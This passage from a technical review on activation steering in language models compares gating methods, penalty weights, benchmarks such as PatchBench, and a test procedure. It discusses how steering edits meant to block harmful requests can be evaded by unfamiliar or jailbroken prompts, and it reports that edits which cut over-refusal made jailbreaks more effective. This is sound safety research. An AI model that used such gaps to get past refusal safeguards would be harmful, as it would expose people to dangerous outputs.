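| Method | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
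|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Mean difference | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| Mean difference, neighbour gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS, no gate | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS, neighbour gate | 63.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS, support gate | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

Without a gate, COBRAS gives the best answers on TruthfulQA, but the model almost completely loses its ability to do math. Adding the support gate restores accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU but lowers the TruthfulQA score by 3.3 points.

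Much of this protection comes from switching steering off. At p = 0.7, the gate retained on average 7 per cent of the step size on GSM8K and none on MMLU, so unchanged accuracy there is expected. Dalili and colleagues note that these two tests also use a different prompt format from TruthfulQA, with worked examples before the question. The gate may be responding to the format as much as the subject, and a mathematics question in the TruthfulQA format could still receive strong steering.

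Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, is a harder case because it uses the same instructions as TruthfulQA. On this dataset, the gate kept half of the step size. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the TruthfulQA score from 62.1 to 66.3 per cent but lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 66.9 to 60.3 per cent, compared with 67.1 per cent for the unsteered model.

The neighbour gate requires less setup but is more fragile. Its threshold is a percentile of the distances between undesired examples, and raising it from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5 to 11.6 per cent. Dalili and colleagues attribute this to setting the threshold with activations from questions plus answers but applying the gate to prompts alone. The support gate uses prompts for both and responds more gradually.

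Neither gate checks the activation after the edit, so steering that is too strong can still push a familiar prompt's activations into an unnatural state.

### Requirements and risks

The four approaches differ mainly in what engineers have to know or collect beforehand.

| Approach | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| CL loss | Labels for each variable and natural examples of each combination | The average of natural states may not behave like any of them |
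| GLP | A billion unlabelled activations and a large trained generator | Noise can undo the edit or remove other information |
| Curved steering | Labels and a known shape for the concept | The curve may erase what else the activation encoded |
| Support gate | Desired and undesired examples, plus familiar prompts | Unusual inputs that need the edit don't receive it |

The experiments used different models and tasks, so their results don't rank the methods. The risk in the last row matters most for safety. If the edit is supposed to block harmful requests, an attacker has an incentive to write prompts unlike the examples, and a gate that doesn't edit unfamiliar inputs would let them through. AlphaSteer's null-space constraint instead protects activations that resemble those from harmless prompts and allows edits elsewhere.

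The first two approaches can cancel the edit's intended effect. For control, this is mostly an inconvenience, since engineers can see that the behaviour has disappeared and strengthen the edit or weaken the correction. It is harder to deal with in interpretability, where the lost effect may have been a false lead that depended on an unnatural state, or the correction may have removed a real signal.

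The network with the silent unit contains one case of each, since projection cancels both flips but only one of them relied on that unit. Grant and colleagues also suggest auditing which ReLU units an edit switches on. Here the audit would distinguish the two cases, because only the false lead activates a unit that is silent for every natural state.

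## Choosing the penalty weight and testing what it preserves

A penalty cancels the edit if its weight λ is too large and leaves the damage in place if λ is too small. With the penalty λ(a² + c²) on the edit (a, c) from the two-coordinate example, the best a is 2.82 at λ = 0.01, 1.18 at λ = 0.1 and 0.22 at λ = 1. The probability of the desired answer falls from 0.94 to 0.76 and then to 0.56. These values of λ don't apply to other penalties or models, so engineers usually train the intervention at several weights and use validation data to choose between the results.

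### Comparing edits at equal success

A higher λ can reduce damage simply by weakening the edit, so less damage doesn't prove that the penalty works. Suppose training without a penalty gives the edit (1, −3), and a penalty shrinks it to (0.5, −1.5). The squared change in the second coordinate falls by 75 per cent, from 9 to 2.25, but the probability of the desired answer also falls, from 0.73 to 0.62. Halving the steering strength would have produced the same edit. A penalty that led to (0.5, 0) would do better than halving the strength, because this edit also gives a probability of 0.62 but leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

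Engineers can tell the two cases apart by varying the steering strength for each λ and plotting success on desired examples against damage. If a penalty only shrinks the edit, the curve is the same as with no penalty. A useful penalty reduces damage at the same level of success. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a score at a single strength doesn't show this tradeoff.

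*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for steering, prompting and fine-tuning methods on two Gemma-2 chat models. Success was scored from 0 to 2 by how clearly a response expressed a concept. Damage was the equal-weight average of eleven measures, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage. However, one steering method, A-PSR, beats the prompt on an older combined score that counts only concept expression, relevance and fluency. The ranking therefore depends on what counts as damage, and weighting the eleven measures equally is only one option.

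Equal settings don't guarantee equal amounts of editing either. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared steering each token with probability p and steering a block of the first 32 tokens with probability p. At p = 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B, the first method reduced the toxicity score by 0.237 and the second by 0.105, but the first edited 49 per cent of the tokens and the second only 13 per cent. When the two methods edited similar shares of tokens (29 and 27 per cent), the reductions were 0.193 and 0.230, so the first method's apparent advantage disappeared.

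### A fixed limit on the shift

Engineers can also do without λ and maximise success subject to R ≤ ε, where R is the shift and ε is a fixed limit. If the problem is convex, every limit that restricts the edit corresponds to some λ, so both approaches give the same trade-off curve between success and shift. A limit is easier to interpret because a KL divergence of 0.1 means the same thing for every method, unlike a weight of 0.1. But an edit may use the whole allowance, as In-Distribution Steering does, even when a smaller change would be enough.

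*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) compares interventions in a grid-world task at a common target KL of 0.1. It sets each strength from the Fisher curvature along the steering direction, without searching over strengths. Under the second-order approximation KL ≈ ½m²vᵀFv, the strength for a budget ε is

m = √(2ε / vᵀFv).

In the earlier example with two equally likely tokens, raising one token's logit has a curvature of 0.25, so the formula gives m = 0.89. The exact divergence is 0.09. If the token starts with a probability of 0.1, m is 1.49 and the exact divergence is 0.20, twice the budget. Engineers who set a strength this way should therefore measure the divergence afterwards.

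*PIVOT* (2026), which trains steering vectors for a tutoring model, combines the two approaches by using both a penalty on the vector's length and a hard maximum. COAST instead fixes the change along the target direction and minimises the collateral damage.

### A penalty that removed the edit

A sweep over λ can fail to find a useful penalty weight. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) tried to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stop reasoning once it could give the correct answer. Adding a difference-of-means vector at layer 18 shortens the model's reasoning, and they trained the model's weights up to that layer to produce the same effect without the vector.

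The scalar target objective rewarded only movement along the vector's axis. It made the reasoning 14 to 43 per cent longer, and accuracy on the 24 training problems fell from 81 per cent to as low as 57 per cent. The reconstruction objective, which trained the activation to match the whole steered one, shortened the reasoning by 25 per cent and kept accuracy at 79 per cent.

Jayabahu and Adeleke suspected that the scalar target failed because it did not constrain the other directions. The scalar target caused at least 5.22 units of off-axis movement for each unit along the axis, compared with at most 3.66 for reconstruction. The off-axis movement was still smaller than the unedited model's average natural variation in those directions, so it would rarely have exceeded a limit based on natural variation.

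To test their suspicion, they added a penalty to the scalar target:

λ‖h′⊥ − h⊥‖²,

where ⊥ marks the part of an activation perpendicular to the axis. They fixed a pass mark in advance. Before they would test the model on new problems, off-axis movement had to be at most 0.465, and at most 3.66 times the movement along the axis. The table gives both movements as multiples of the steering vector's length.

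| Objective | Movement along the axis | Movement off the axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.0828 | 0.303 | 3.66 |
| Scalar target, no penalty | 0.1474 | 0.769 | 5.22 |
| Scalar target, λ = 1 | 0.0120 | 0.053 | 4.43 |
| Scalar target, λ = 4 | 0.0046 | 0.044 | 9.46 |
| Scalar target, λ = 16 | 0.0008 | 0.041 | 50.91 |

No penalty weight passed. Off-axis movement fell far below 0.465, but the intended movement fell too. At λ = 16, only half a per cent of the intended movement was left, and the model was almost indistinguishable from the unedited model.

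Jayabahu and Adeleke call the result uninformative about whether an off-axis penalty can rescue the scalar target, because no run kept enough of the edit to test this. At most, they think it weakly suggests that this penalty, at these weights, reduces intended and unintended movement nearly one for one. They noticed that the ratio improved at λ = 1 but chose not to try smaller weights. Choosing a new weight based on the results of a failed test would defeat the purpose of fixing the pass mark in advance.

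Keeping the sweep's range unchanged is right for testing a hypothesis, but engineers who only want a good λ should also try smaller values. A weight of 1 already removed 92 per cent of the intended movement, so any useful weight is probably below 1.

The reconstruction objective gives another reason to think that the balance was wrong. Its target h\* differs from the original activation only along the axis, so by Pythagoras' theorem

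‖h′ − h\*‖² = (error along the axis)² + ‖h′⊥ − h⊥‖².

Reconstruction therefore already contains the same off-axis penalty, with the same weight as its on-axis term, and it preserved enough of the edit to work. The two objectives also measure movement along the axis differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the relative weights.

### Three guards tested as one

Simple guards can replace a trained penalty, but they raise the same question of whether they only weaken the edit. Eshraghi and colleagues combine steering with three of them:

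- Norm rescaling restores the edited activation to its original length.
- Clamping keeps the activation's component along the steering vector within a set range.
- A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the model has already generated.

Only the first two act on activations. The repetition penalty acts on the output probabilities and would reduce repetition whatever state the activations were in.

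On part of the toxicity test with Gemma-2-2B, turning on all three guards lowered perplexity from about 82 to about 30 and cut repeated phrases to about a third. The test turned the guards on and off together, so it can't separate their effects. The repetition penalty could explain much of the drop in repetition, but it is an unlikely cause of the drop in perplexity, because repetitive text usually has low perplexity.

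Eshraghi and colleagues argue that the improvement doesn't come from weaker steering, because they used the same strength setting in both conditions, but the guards change the edit that this setting produces. For example, adding (5, 0) to the activation (3, 4) gives (8, 4), and rescaling this to the original length of 5 gives about (4.47, 2.24). The first coordinate rises by 1.47 instead of 5, and the second falls by 1.76 even though the steering vector's second coordinate is 0. The comparison reports perplexity and repetition but not toxicity. Running all eight combinations of guards at equal toxicity would show what each guard contributes.

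### PatchBench: damage close to the target

Perplexity and general exams can miss damage to a model's behavior on inputs that resemble the target. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, October 2026) tests for this damage in steering methods that repair jailbreaks. It calls these repairs "activation patching", although the methods don't copy activations between runs. The benchmark contains 400 harmful requests that a model answered, 50 for each of eight models.

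For each request, another language model writes 29 similar prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations. Five are harmless prompts with the same structure, and five are harmless prompts that reuse the dangerous words. Canesse and colleagues count a refusal of a harmless neighbour as collateral damage. They report two scores:

- The harmful neighbour correction score (HNCS) is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refuses, including the original request.
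- The benign neighbour preservation score (BNPS) is the percentage of harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse.

The tests covered AlphaSteer, CAST, AST and AdaSteer. AST adds a refusal vector on every prompt, and AdaSteer adjusts the strengths of two vectors to suit each prompt. The table shows results for two of the models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: HNCS | BNPS | MMLU (%) | Gemma-3-4B: HNCS | BNPS | MMLU (%) |
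|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |

CAST hardly changes MMLU accuracy on either model, but both refuse many more harmless neighbours, and BNPS falls by 26.3 and 22.0 points. On Gemma, AlphaSteer lowers MMLU accuracy by 10.2 points but BNPS by only 4, so neither test can replace the other.

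The results include only one strength for each method, which makes most of the comparisons hard to interpret. But on Llama, AST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer correct nearly the same share of harmful prompts, and AlphaSteer clearly preserves the largest share of harmless ones. The ranking is different on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model. AlphaSteer has the highest HNCS there (79.7) but the lowest BNPS (74.8), while AST has an HNCS of 62.5 and a BNPS of 94.5.

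AlphaSteer's losses on Llama-3.1-8B come mostly from harmless prompts that share the attack's structure, rather than those with dangerous words. Its reference prompts may not have covered that structure. BNPS also counts only refusals, so a confused answer to a harmless prompt would count as preserved behaviour.

### General ability, related behaviour and robustness

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity that an edit should have. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means preserving behaviour closely related to the target, and robust specificity means preserving that related behaviour when the inputs change, as in a jailbreak.

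Four chat models were steered to stop refusing harmless questions. The training data included examples of refusing harmful questions, to protect that related behaviour. The table gives the changes caused by steering, in percentage points, as ranges over five methods. The last two columns cover the share of safe responses to harmful requests.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Plain requests | Requests with a jailbreak |
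|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8 to +3 | −10 to +1 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −29 to −1 | −3 to +5 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8 to +2 | −8 to +1 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −1 to 0 | +4 | −16 to −10 |

Most methods preserved general ability and the refusal of plain harmful requests, but all of them made jailbreaks more effective on every model. Goyal and Daumé III found that, in Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lie close to harmless questions. An edit that makes the model comply with harmless questions therefore also affects harmful requests with a jailbreak. A preservation penalty on plain harmful requests would not prevent this, because their activations lie elsewhere.

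Testing in other languages can also reveal damage. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with methods trained on English and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Mean-difference steering expressed the concept as well as it did in English, but the loss in relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58, both on two-point scales.

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite this threefold distinction and try to protect related behaviour by changing the layer that receives the edit. They replace one MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer in which most activations are zero, and train it with three losses. The first rewards the target behaviour under steering. The second penalises KL divergence from the original model on harmful requests under the same steering, and the third penalises divergence when steering is off. Engineers can then fit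 ordinary steering vectors to the new layer without adding their own penalty.

Yu and colleagues targeted corrigibility, which they measured as the probability of the corrigible answer to two-choice questions. On Gemma-3-4B, a vector trained only for this target raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11.4 to 42.5 per cent. With the new layer, the rate was 14.4 per cent and the corrigibility score was almost the same (79.6 per cent, compared with 79.7). This is strong evidence that the protection doesn't come merely from a weaker effect on corrigibility. However, the new layer itself accounts for part of the score, since it raised corrigibility from 77.1 to 78.5 per cent before any steering.

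Yu and colleagues tested harmful requests from three datasets they had kept out of training, so the protection extends beyond its reference inputs. The result is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because disguising a request is a bigger change than drawing it from a new dataset. All three losses had a weight of one, so it is unclear how much the outcome depends on their balance.

### A test procedure

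These results suggest the following procedure for choosing λ and checking the penalty:

1. Divide the inputs into training, validation and test sets, and use only the validation set to choose λ and the steering strength.
2. Train one edit without the penalty and others at several values of λ. The smallest should leave the edit almost unchanged, and the largest should almost remove it.
3. For each edit, find the strength that reaches the same success on validation inputs, and choose the λ that does the least damage there.
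4. On the test inputs, measure the shift in a way that the loss did not. After training with a covariance penalty, for example, measure the paired change in activations, which would reveal a reversed sign.
5. Scale the unpenalised edit to the same average length as the penalised one and repeat the tests. If success and damage are the same, the penalty has only shortened the edit.
6. Test general abilities, close neighbours of the target, and contexts unlike the training data, such as other languages, prompt formats and jailbreaks.

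In the last step, engineers should keep whole types of attack out of training and validation. Goyal and Daumé III warn that an edit tuned on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones.

A random direction of the same length is a useful addition to step 5. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), steering a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a strength of 20 caused a KL divergence of 0.076, and a matched random direction caused 0.041, so we would expect almost any edit of this size to cause more than half of that disturbance. A random direction can also test whether the intended effect depends on the direction chosen. When Jayabahu and Adeleke trained with a random direction instead of the halt vector, the reasoning on the training problems became 10 per cent longer instead of 25 per cent shorter.

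The test sets also have to be large enough to detect small losses. At the same strength, MMLU accuracy in the context-grounding experiment fell from 42.3 to 40.0 per cent on 1,000 questions. That drop is about one standard error, so even with this many questions a two-point loss is hard to distinguish from chance.

For interpretability, the target in step 3 should instead be the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, which Tanyel and Ayvaz used as their reference. Researchers can then compare the shifts caused by the edits that reach this target.
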